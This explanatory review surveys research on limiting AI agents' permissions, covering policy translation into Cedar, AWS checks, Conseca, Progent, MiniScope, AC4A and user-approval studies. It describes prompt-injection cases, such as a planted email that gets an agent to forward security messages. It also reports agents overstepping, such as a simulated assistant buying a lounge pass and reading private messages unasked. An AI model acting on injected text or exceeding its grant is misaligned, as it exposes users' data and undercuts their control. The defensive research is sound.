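The checks flagged 75 sentences, about a tenth of the total, and caught 26 of the 31 errors, so a reviewer could find most of the errors by reading only the flagged sentences. But the checks caught only one of the four dropped conditions. Dropping a condition from a permission makes it broader, as when "may read receipts until the report is filed" becomes "may read receipts". Four cases are too few to estimate how often the checks miss dropped conditions.

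The judge was better at catching another kind of overly broad permission, in which the rule names too broad a resource. The researchers replaced the resource in each of 120 permissions with a broader one, such as a patient's whole record where the sentence allowed only the patient's medical identifier. The judge caught 109 of these errors, while checks that only test whether the graph is well formed caught 11.

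Even a template that matches the original rule can lose its meaning when it is exported for enforcement. The software that enforces the graph cannot evaluate conditions, so the ordinary export grants every conditional permission at all times, which gives too much access in 98 of 715 permissions. Habib and colleagues recommend a strict export that leaves those permissions out and lists them for the application to handle.

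They also sent 390 test requests to the enforcement software, which gave the expected answer to all of them under both exports. The software refused 23 requests under the strict export that it granted under the ordinary one. Both exports could still pass every test because the expected answers came from the compiled policy, not from the original sentences.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

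Accuracy scores usually give an unneeded permission and a missing one the same weight. Suppose a traveller's agent needs 12 of the 8,000 messages in her mailbox. One rule refuses access to all 8,000, and another allows the 12 it needs plus 12 about her health. Each rule is wrong about 12 messages, so both are 99.85 percent accurate, but only the first rule's mistakes can be fixed afterwards, by granting the missing permissions.

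The score also depends on what counts as success. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) had models translate requirements into Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed. They tested each policy against a *ceiling*, the most it may allow, and a *floor*, the least it must allow. A solver compared them over all possible requests, so the result did not depend on the choice of examples. The table shows how the same outputs score under different standards.

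| Outputs | Standard | Share that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Habib and colleagues, 714 sentences | Compiles | 100% |
| | Faithful, allowing minor problems | 95.7% |
| | Correct with no problem | 77.0% |
| | Identical to an annotator's rules | 44.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 on 375 requirements | Valid Cedar | 100% |
| | Individual checks passed, on average | 73.1% |
| | Every check passed | 30.7% |

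Requiring an exact match with an annotator's rules is too strict, because two careful people often name the same resource differently. But the faithfulness standard is lenient in a way that matters for privacy, since its "minor problems" include overly general names. If a sentence lets patients see their upcoming appointments but the rule covers all appointments, the rule also gives them access to past ones.

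GPT-6 Astra did about as well as Claude Opus 5. It wrote valid Cedar in 97.9 percent of cases and passed every check in 33.6 percent. Each model had one attempt per requirement and no feedback. Both can clearly write valid Cedar, so their errors probably come from reasoning about permissions.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how such errors arise. A company lets its finance managers issue payments during business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also have been approved, except when the manager is on the corporate network. It is natural to write the exception as a rule of its own:

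```
allow a finance manager to issue a payment
  if   it is business hours
  and  the invoice is approved

allow a finance manager to issue a payment
  if   the request comes from the corporate network
```

Each rule looks reasonable, but together they let a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight. The exception was meant to lift only the requirement for an approved invoice, so it belongs inside the original rule:

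```
allow a finance manager to issue a payment
  if   it is business hours
  and  (the invoice is approved
        or the request comes from the corporate network)
```

AutoCedar's results also show why the direction of the errors matters. It builds floors and ceilings from small conditions that a person or a model approves one at a time, then has a model write the policy. On 200 requirements with known correct policies, it produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases (89 percent), compared with 132 when the same model translated the requirements directly. Three runs did not finish, which leaves 19 wrong policies. Vatsa and colleagues traced all 19 to faults in the floors or ceilings, so the policies had passed every check. In 17 of them, the floor required access that the correct policy denies, so nearly all the wrong policies granted too much access, which the success rate alone does not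 show.

Translation is much easier when the vocabulary is small and fixed. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on about a thousand cases from one invented organisation, with six actions such as read, edit and share. It then solved 243 of 256 new combinations of rules, up from 20 before training. The same automated process generated the training cases and marked the answers, so the model may partly have learned how that process resolves ambiguous sentences. A mail service also has a small, fixed vocabulary, and a translator trained for it might handle senders and dates very well, but it would be no better than any other translator at determining whether the client dinner counts.

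### Amazon's tool for writing rules in English

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a version of this pipeline to companies that build agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway where fixed code checks each of the agent's tool calls against the company's rules. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. Developers can write the rules in Cedar or in English. In an example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a sentence allows a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500, and the Cedar version compares the amount of each refund with 500.

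*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an AWS blog post from May 2026, describes how the tool automatically checks rules drafted by a language model. Software first confirms that a rule refers only to tools and inputs that exist. A program called Cedar Analysis then converts the rule into a mathematical formula and uses automated reasoning to look for logical errors.

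It can find a rule that allows everything, such as one that permits a discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100. It can find a rule that no request can satisfy, such as one requiring a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, where the author wrote "and" but meant "or". It can also find rules that together allow too little. If one rule lets Gold customers process refunds under $100 and another forbids them any refund under $500, the permission never has any effect.

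The program can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exclusion, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks stricter. The program reports that the new version is more permissive. People easily miss such mistakes. Because the analysis covers all possible requests, finding them does not depend on someone thinking of the right test.

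However, these checks examine the rule without comparing it with the sentence. They can detect a rule that allows everything, but not one that allows somewhat more than the author wanted. If the model wrote 5,000 instead of 500 in the refund rule, the rule would still pass, because it would name a real tool, allow some refunds, refuse others and conflict with nothing. The traveller's date range would also pass, although it lets the assistant read the message from her doctor. Vatsa and colleagues make the same distinction, describing Amazon's checks as tests of generic properties and those of their own system, AutoCedar, as tests against a target that someone has reviewed for each requirement. AWS reports that its checks significantly improve the accuracy of the generated rules, but gives no figure in its post.

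The checks also can't detect a condition that the author forgot. In an example from AWS's writing guide, a sentence lets certain users update insurance coverage but doesn't require the insurance policy to be active. The sentence is clear English and translates into a valid rule, so only someone who knows the business can tell that it is incomplete.

AWS also advises authors to replace phrases like "when the amount is reasonable" with a specific figure. This is good advice for a company with a refund limit, but the traveller would find it harder to follow, because "needed for the expense report" is also vague and she has no figure to replace it with.

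Some of her limits also depend on earlier events, such as whether the assistant has already filed the report. AWS supports a newer language, Dogwood, for rules about earlier events in the same session, such as requiring approval before a transfer. Dogwood could probably express "until the report is filed" if the assistant reads the emails and files the report in one session.

### When a model writes its own limits

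One objection to letting a model translate the rules is that it is circular. Rules are enforced outside the model because nobody can fully trust it. Surapani and colleagues, for example, do not treat the model that plans an agent's work as inherently trusted, and they want its proposed actions checked against policy. If the same model translates the traveller's sentence, it writes its own limits, and the fixed code will enforce whatever it wrote. This can go wrong even if the model is not malicious. The FORTIS benchmark found that models tend to choose overly broad tools, so they might well write overly broad rules too.

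One reply is to use a separate translator that gets the traveller's sentence and the list of fields the mail service can check, but none of her email, so hidden text in a message could not influence it. This is an improvement, but the separation is hard to maintain for the expense report. To write a rule about the right hotel, the translator needs the name of the hotel she booked, and the easiest place to find it is her mailbox.

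Different models can also miss the same errors. When Habib and colleagues repeated their back-translation check with a judge from another model family, the new judge caught only one of the five errors that the original judge had missed.

Pre-approved templates restrict the translator further. A mail provider could offer the form "read messages from these senders between these dates", with at most ten senders and ninety days, and let the model fill in the blanks. The model could still choose the wrong senders, but everyone would know in advance how broad the rule could get. However, some rules won't fit a template. The one that Habib and colleagues use, for example, cannot express quantities, such as a limit of twelve messages.

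The most direct solution is to have a person confirm the rule, which South and colleagues make the last step before enforcement. The traveller has the authority to set the limit, so her approval resolves the circularity if she understands what she is approving. She may still miss errors, but a system can at least give her something she can read. AutoCedar shows the reviewer each small condition in plain English next to the sentence it came from. If the model that translates a rule also writes its English description, the traveller is relying on the same model twice. Habib and colleagues avoid this by generating their English versions from fixed templates.

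*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* proposes another way to limit the damage from a bad translation. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most an agent can receive. A separate policy for each agent can narrow that grant but never widen it. If the traveller's employer bars agents from any mail labelled confidential, and the letter about her salary has that label, a mistranslated sentence cannot release it. The message from her doctor has no such label, so protecting it still depends on a correct translation.

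## Deriving permissions from the task or from earlier choices

A translator needs a sentence stating the permissions, and many people will never write one. The traveller types "prepare my Lisbon expense report" and expects the assistant to start. Several research systems therefore propose the permissions themselves, deriving them from the task she typed, from how an application organises its data and functions, or from what she and other people have allowed before.

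### Drafting a policy from the task

Conseca, the system that Tsai and Bagdasarian present in *Contextual Agent Security*, writes a new policy for every request. The developer first chooses the *trusted context*, which is information that an attacker can't easily alter. In the prototype, this includes the user's name, the date, the email addresses on the system and the names of files. It excludes the text of emails, because anyone can send one.

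A language model receives the task, the trusted context, the documentation for each tool and a few sample policies. For each function, such as "send email", the model writes a rule that states whether the agent may call it, what arguments are allowed, and why. Fixed code then checks every action the agent proposes. If the code blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

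In the paper's example, Alice asks an agent to fetch her unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email from Alice to addresses at work.com if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it to delete anything. This is a sensible draft, but someone who read only the explanation of the sending rule would think the rule was stricter than it is. According to the explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the rule's pattern accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including a stranger's address that ends in "@work.com.example.net".

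The prototype was tested on 20 file and email tasks on a computer with ten invented users. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to a certain employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails. One planted email is weak evidence, but it shows why the policy has to depend on the task, since forwarding the messages was right in one case and wrong in the others.

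As a precaution, Conseca keeps the emails from the model that writes the policy. Its main weakness is that this model therefore can't foresee actions that depend on what the emails say. The model might recognise the hotel's address in the traveller's mailbox, but it can't know that a colleague forwarded one of the invoices. The policy must either exclude the colleague's emails, so that the assistant misses the invoice, or let the assistant read everything the colleague has sent.

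Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with this by letting the policy change as the agent learns more. For the expense report, their system would work roughly like this:

1. A language model reads the traveller's request and the list of tools, and drafts a first policy. It might allow a search for airline emails that mention Lisbon. Fixed code blocks any call that no rule allows.
2. The assistant runs the search and finds the flight confirmation, which gives the dates of the trip.
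3. The model proposes an updated policy, and a solver compares it with the old one over all possible calls.
4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, it takes effect at once. An update that limits the search to the trip's dates would pass. If the new policy allows even one extra call, such as reading the colleague's thread, it needs approval, however many other permissions it removes.

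The permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals. Hidden text in an email might lead the model to propose letting the assistant email a stranger, but the solver will classify the proposal as an expansion and hold it back.

Shi and colleagues tested this on two prompt injection benchmarks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

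Most of the protection came from the first draft of the policy, since the AgentDojo figure was already down to 2.5 percent with updates switched off. The model writes that draft before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered, but this is also when the model has the least information about the task.

Only 6 percent of the proposed updates needed the user's approval, but many benchmark tasks state their goal precisely. The expense report involves more discovery, so it may need approval more often. When approval is needed, the traveller may have to tell a real discovery from an attack. The request to read her colleague's thread and the request to forward her receipts to a new address would both result from something the assistant had read in an email.

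The results are also better evidence about what agents do than about what they read. In the AgentDojo tests, Progent always allowed read-only tools that the researchers considered non-sensitive, and the attacks it blocked were actions such as sending data or moving money. But the traveller worries about an assistant reading her medical results, even if it never sends them anywhere.

*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, treats the task itself as the authorisation, so submitting it permits only the operations it implies. Surapani and colleagues point out that a manipulated request may ask for more than the person intended, and that it can be unclear how to divide a task into operations, as it would be with the client dinner.

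### Computing permissions from the application's structure

A model that drafts a policy has to judge what the task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of that judgement with a calculation. It takes the list of functions the agent plans to call and finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them.

MiniScope first collects from each service's public documentation which functions each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader. It then solves a small optimisation problem. Let x(s) be 1 if the agent requests scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(s) be the number of functions that s allows:

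minimise the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes s,

so that for every call in the plan, x(s) = 1 for at least one scope s that allows the call.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more functions in total than picking scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan has three calls, and the narrowest scope for each allows five functions. The three scopes add up to 15 functions. If a single scope covers all three calls and allows 12, the solver chooses it. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions fall under more than one branch of the hierarchy.

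MiniScope shows the traveller the service's description of any new scope, and she can refuse it or allow it once, for the current session, or always. It keeps her real credentials away from the agent and forwards only the calls that her choices cover.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications and asked language models to pick the scopes instead. Commercial models such as GPT-5 matched the solver's answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 percent. Because MiniScope's solution was the standard, the comparison measures how often the models failed to minimise its objective, not whether users would have preferred the models' choices.

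Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to products already in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 functions, although its advertised actions needed only 32. The extra functions included changing and deleting mail. Claude's Gmail connector requested exactly the 32. Six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined requested more permissions than they needed. MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the user for confirmation on 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

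MiniScope ranks scopes by how many functions they allow, not by how much data those functions reach, which is a problem for the traveller. In Google Calendar, the scopes for reading only public events, or only the user's own, allow more functions than the scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks them as broader. Gmail has no scope for twelve particular messages, so the best option the solver can find for a plan that reads receipts is read-only access to the whole mailbox.

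Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026) checked this in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. To read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either of two scopes. One allows 286 functions, including some that change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 functions across 27 services. Neither contains the other, so which is smaller depends on whether the user worries more about damage or exposure. A solver that minimizes the number of functions would choose the scope that can change data.

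This happened in 29.8 to 33.3 percent of the tasks that Xu built from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office data, and in 3.2 percent of those built from Google's services. Xu derived the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real requests may differ. Xu also had six leading models choose among sufficient grants. In 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions, the grant they picked had no smaller version among the options, so current models rarely take permissions they don't need when shown the options. But in 22.1 percent of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

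*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes permissions that can be much finer than scopes. Each application arranges its data in a hierarchy, such as years, months and days for a calendar. It also supplies a function that uses the details of each call to work out which permission the call needs. For example, a request for events from 1 to 31 January 2024 needs permission to read January 2024. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if none remain.

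A mail service could use the same design to arrange messages by sender and thread, and the traveller could then grant access to exactly twelve. Searching would be harder, because a search for "Lisbon" would need permission to read every message it might return. Similarly, in one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, which protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game, the function that lists past games needs permission to read all of them because it returns all of them. The mail service could leave out the results that the assistant may not see, but then the assistant would never learn that the colleague's email exists.

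AC4A also relies on the application to describe its own calls correctly. If the calendar reports that a call needs only January when it really reads until mid-February, AC4A will let the call through without the user knowing. Rounding up, on the other hand, can require more permission than the call needs. A request for the 46 days from 1 January to 15 February may need permission for two whole months.

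When AC4A blocks a call, the agent can ask for the permission, look for a way around the block, or have a language model draft the permission for the user to confirm. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, the model both drafts and grants the permission. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a record of what happened. They evaluate AC4A with two case studies, the game and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. Case studies can show that a design works, but not how accurately the developers of a hundred different applications would describe their calls.

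### The smallest permissions for a poor plan

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. If the assistant plans to copy the whole mailbox to an outside service that scans for receipts, even the smallest set of permissions for that plan will be far too large. FORTIS found that models tend to choose broad tools, which makes such plans more likely.

Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. Let g be the goal and q the quality that the result must reach, and let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach it. For a plan π, let A(π) be the permissions it requires, and let G be the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

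π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

It should find a good enough plan that needs nothing beyond what the person has already allowed. If several plans qualify, Zhou and Zhang would choose among them by how much access, disclosure, and user effort each requires and what it costs to run.

Suppose the traveller has allowed the assistant to read mail from her listed senders between 1 March and 15 May and to fill in the expense form. That is G. The assistant could collect the receipts in either of these ways:

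| | Search plan | Upload plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does | Reads the listed senders' mail from those dates | Copies the mailbox to a receipt-scanning service |
| Needed messages found | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Permissions required, A(π) | Read the listed senders' mail from those dates; fill in the form | Read all mail; send it to the service; fill in the form |
| Is A(π) ⊆ G? | Yes | No |

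If the finance office accepts a report with two gaps marked, the search plan is good enough and the assistant should use it. The upload plan finds more, but the assistant doesn't need to propose it.

If the finance office insists on all twelve, the search plan no longer meets the threshold and the upload plan still exceeds the grant. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system should then propose a limited addition to the grant, negotiate a lesser result or ask for clarification. The assistant could also ask the traveller to forward the two missing receipts. That plan finds all twelve messages within the existing grant, but it takes a minute of her time, so a system that minimised only her effort would never suggest it.

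The condition is harder to apply than to state, because A(π) can only be as precise as the permissions the service offers. On Gmail, both plans need the same scope to read messages, so a planner that compares only scopes could not distinguish reading ten emails from reading 8,000. The condition becomes useful when permissions can specify senders and dates, as they could in a system like AC4A.

The assistant also has to gather some information before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising some limited exploration first. Gmail's scope for headers and labels would suit this quite well, although it would also reveal that her doctor had written, which some people would mind.

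Some plans are hard to compare even with full information. One might read sensitive mail on the traveller's own computer, while another sends harmless receipts to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang would have the system return both plans and explain the trade-off. Xu gives similar advice about grants that have no smallest member.

### Predicting what a person would allow

Any of these systems would give two people with the same task, mail service and plan much the same permissions, even if one would share a hotel bill that the other would rather keep private. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn these differences in preference from people's earlier choices.

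They recruited 205 adults in the United States for a *vignette study*, in which participants respond to short invented situations. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant. Five questions asked which tools and data the assistant would need for a request. Another 20 asked whether it could share particular data with a tool, and the possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never". In five of those 20, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. A language model drafted the situations, which ranged from entertainment to finance, and the researchers reviewed them.

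Participants' choices depended heavily on the subject of the request. They chose "always" for 55.6 percent of the data in entertainment requests but only 22.2 percent in finance. The tool also mattered within a single subject. For travel, they chose "always" 34.4 percent of the time when the tool was email and 17.8 percent when it was cloud storage, which in these situations held documents such as passport scans. Older participants were less likely to choose "always", and people who knew AI well were more likely to. Men and women hardly differed.

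Participants' beliefs about what the assistant needed also shaped their answers, and those beliefs were often wrong. They shared unnecessary data about 78 percent of the time when they thought it was necessary, and refused 62.5 percent of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. The assistant's mistakes made some participants warier. When it also asked for things it didn't need, 25.6 percent never chose "always", compared with 17.2 percent when it asked only for what it needed.

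Many participants made consistent choices from one subject to the next, and many had preferences like those of other participants. Of the pairs who answered the same questions, 69.7 percent had similar preferences for at least 60 percent of the data types. Wu and colleagues therefore built a predictor that combines *collaborative filtering* with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use for recommendations, predicts a person's choices from those of people who chose similarly in the past. The language model receives the filter's most confident suggestions, along with the person's own past choices, age group, education, gender and attitudes to privacy and AI. It then outputs "share" or "don't share" with a confidence score.

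The table shows the predictor's results with different amounts of history. The first row is a simple baseline calculated from the study's data, in which 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share.

| Method | Correct decisions | Refusals it turned into sharing | Permissions it wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Predictor, no history | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
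| Predictor, 1–4 past requests | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| Predictor, 4–16 past requests | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without any history, the predictor was right slightly less often than a program that shares everything, although it correctly predicted far more of the refusals. Adding a few past requests improved its predictions a lot. When it answered only if its confidence was very high, 94.4 percent of its answers were right, but it left 74.1 percent of the decisions to the user.

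The test was easier than real use because it included only the decisions that participants had marked "always" or "never". On average, they had marked more than half of their answers "ask me next time", presumably where they were least sure. Wu and colleagues also say they left the unnecessary requests out of most of their analyses. If that includes the predictor's tests, they never tried it on the requests that are most important to refuse.

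Accuracy also varied with the type of data and the person. The predictor was always right about fitness goals but right only 75.9 percent of the time about travel itineraries and 59.1 percent about payment details, both of which belong in an expense report. It withheld 87.5 percent of the payment details that people were willing to share. For travel history and employment details, it chose to share in 28.6 percent of the cases where people had refused. It was right 97.6 percent of the time on average for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7 percent for the fifth it predicted worst, and a new user has no way to know which group she is in.

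Suppose the traveller let this predictor decide whether to share each of the 8,000 messages in her mailbox, when she would share only the 12 that are needed. At the average error rates, it would release about ten of the 12, along with 15.2 percent of the other 7,988, or about 1,214 messages. Fewer than one in a hundred of the released messages would be needed. In the study, 92.8 percent of what the predictor shared was data that people wanted to share, but they were willing to share most of what they were asked about. Nearly everything in a mailbox should stay private, so even a modest error rate releases many private messages.

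The same predictor does much less damage when a narrow rule limits which messages the assistant can request. If the assistant may request only the 60 messages from the listed senders, ten of which it needs, the predictor would release eight or nine needed messages and about eight others. If the predictor were used only where its confidence was very high, the traveller would have to make about 44 of the 60 decisions. These are rough estimates, because Wu and colleagues tested types of data rather than individual emails, and real errors would cluster around certain senders and subjects.

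### A policy nobody wrote

The best argument for deriving permissions is that people don't set them very well themselves. None of Wu and colleagues' participants gave the right permissions for every type of data they saw, and only 18.7 percent did so for at least 90 percent of the types. Without a derived policy, people usually click "Allow" and open the whole mailbox instead of writing a careful rule by hand. Even a mediocre draft from Conseca or Progent would be narrower than that. These drafts take the traveller almost no effort, and fixed code then enforces them.

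Predicting permissions from earlier choices can also account for differences between users that a task description leaves out. If the traveller always refuses to share anything about her health, a system that remembers this could keep the pharmacy receipt out of the report without her having to think of it each time.

A predictor trained on what people clicked could repeat their mistakes, and people in the study often shared data that the assistant didn't need. A user's preferences may also change. If she falls out with the colleague who booked the hotel, predictions based on her past choices will be wrong until she corrects them.

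A derived policy also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what the assistant does. If the assistant reads the letter about the traveller's salary, she can say that she never agreed to that, and the developer can say that the software inferred the permission from her request. Conseca attaches a reason to each rule, and a user, developer or outside expert can read the log afterwards. But it writes a new policy for every task, so someone who gives the assistant ten tasks a day would have ten policies to read, and Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that such policies are "less auditable". Wu and colleagues' predictor gives the traveller a decision and a confidence score but no rule to read, and it bases the decision partly on a comparison with strangers' answers.

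The published figures don't show which of these systems would serve her best, because they measure different things. Progent's results measure the number of successful attacks, MiniScope's measure the number of permitted functions, and Wu and colleagues' measure agreement with a person's own answers. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for judging such mechanisms, and argue that evaluations should consider wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

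The traveller can supply a missing receipt later, but she can't take back a released message. A predictor could therefore refuse some requests on her behalf and pass the rest to her, but never grant any. She would answer more questions than Wu and colleagues intended, but a wrong prediction could not give an agent access to her mail.

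## What people do when they set or approve permissions

Every design described so far relies on the traveller to approve a scope, check a translated rule, or decide the cases that a predictor leaves to her. How well each design protects her mail therefore depends partly on how people make these decisions.

In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions when a user installed it, and a user who found them excessive could cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study. In a talk, co-author Egelman (2012) said that 17.5 percent of survey respondents claimed to look at permissions. In the laboratory, 17 percent of participants looked at them during installation, and 42 percent did not know they existed. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.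 Android has since changed how it asks for permissions, but researchers who study AI agents still cite these figures as a warning that people may neither read nor understand a permission they are shown.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

An Android user saw the permission list once per app, while an agent may ask for approval before every step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts.

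That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. It matters more whether people notice a dangerous one. The website Hyrax describes a test in which Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier, so it has an interest in how the comparison comes out. That interest is less likely to explain the decline in people's attention over a session.

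However, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. They may find a plan more worth reading than repeated requests to run commands, because it comes up once and covers the whole task.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking ("YOLO mode"). Some of these users knew the risk but did not want to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Many prompts are also hard to understand. In 31 reports, the prompt lacked information users needed. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

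### An experiment with rules written in advance

If frequent questions wear people out, one remedy is to ask once and apply the answer every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, errands and a trip to the airport.

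The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, which here means that they went beyond the request. The assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, for instance, and to read the user's private messages. Yan divided the participants among three designs:

- **Individual approval.** The participant allowed or denied every action.
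- **Automated review.** A language model had compared each action with the request beforehand. The assistant carried out the eight actions that the model passed and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Rules written in advance.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions with none of these consequences ran automatically.

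| | Individual approval | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules that people wrote blocked less overreach than individual approval or automated review. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated the difference at 20.1 percentage points for individual approval (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points for automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs, so the two stricter ones did not block more overreach by stopping the whole task.

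A study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance, so Yan also applied a Holm correction across six tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. After the correction, the difference from individual approval was still statistically significant (p = 0.0089), but the difference from automated review no longer was (p = 0.0679, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

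Yan's preregistered tests found no reliable evidence that rules saved time overall or matched people's earlier preferences better than automated review did. Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40 percent, but writing them took roughly half a minute. The saving might grow over weeks of use, because people would write the rules only once.

The assignment was not fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the first round to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 first-round participants, however, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

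### Choosing to be asked

Most of the rules that participants wrote postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

Postponing the decision made sense for three of the four consequences. For example, a "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride, while an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Private information was different because the task required neither of the two actions in that category, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. "Never" would have blocked both without interfering with the task. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", two chose "allow", and 23 chose "ask".

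Those 23 people then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received to read private data. If they had all chosen "never" instead, the group would have blocked 52.7 percent of all overreach, almost as much as the automated review group. But they couldn't foresee what the rule would cover when they wrote it, so they had a good reason to leave the decision until later.

The table shows how often participants approved each action beyond the request when the assistant asked them about it.

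| Action | Individual approval | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
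| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because it includes only people whose rule was "ask". It leaves out those who had chosen "never", who saw no prompt and were presumably the most cautious participants. But a difference remains when everyone in the rules group is counted, with 60.4 percent of the overreach going ahead, compared with 40.3 percent under individual approval.

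The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since the automated review group saw about as few and approved less. Perhaps people who had written rules felt the rules were already protecting them, and relaxed. Yan's data can't confirm this. But participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they allowed.

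People also went against their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar cases, such as an assistant reading private messages without being told to. Some answered "never" but then wrote an "ask" rule for the category. When the assistant later asked them about 56 such actions, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, or they may have found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding request than a hypothetical one.

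The experiment's definition of overreach is debatable in borderline cases. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, which suggests they saw the call as help. But the pattern holds without that action. Participants approved 32 percent of the other overreaching requests under individual approval, 40 percent under automated review, and 61 percent with rules.

One simulated day can't show how people behave over months. The session took about 11 minutes, and no real money or messages were at stake. People might tire of the prompts, tighten their rules after an unpleasant surprise, or be more careful with a real bank account. The conditions also favoured individual approval, because participants saw only 18 prompts, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers missed nearly everything. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect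 of writing one's own rules.

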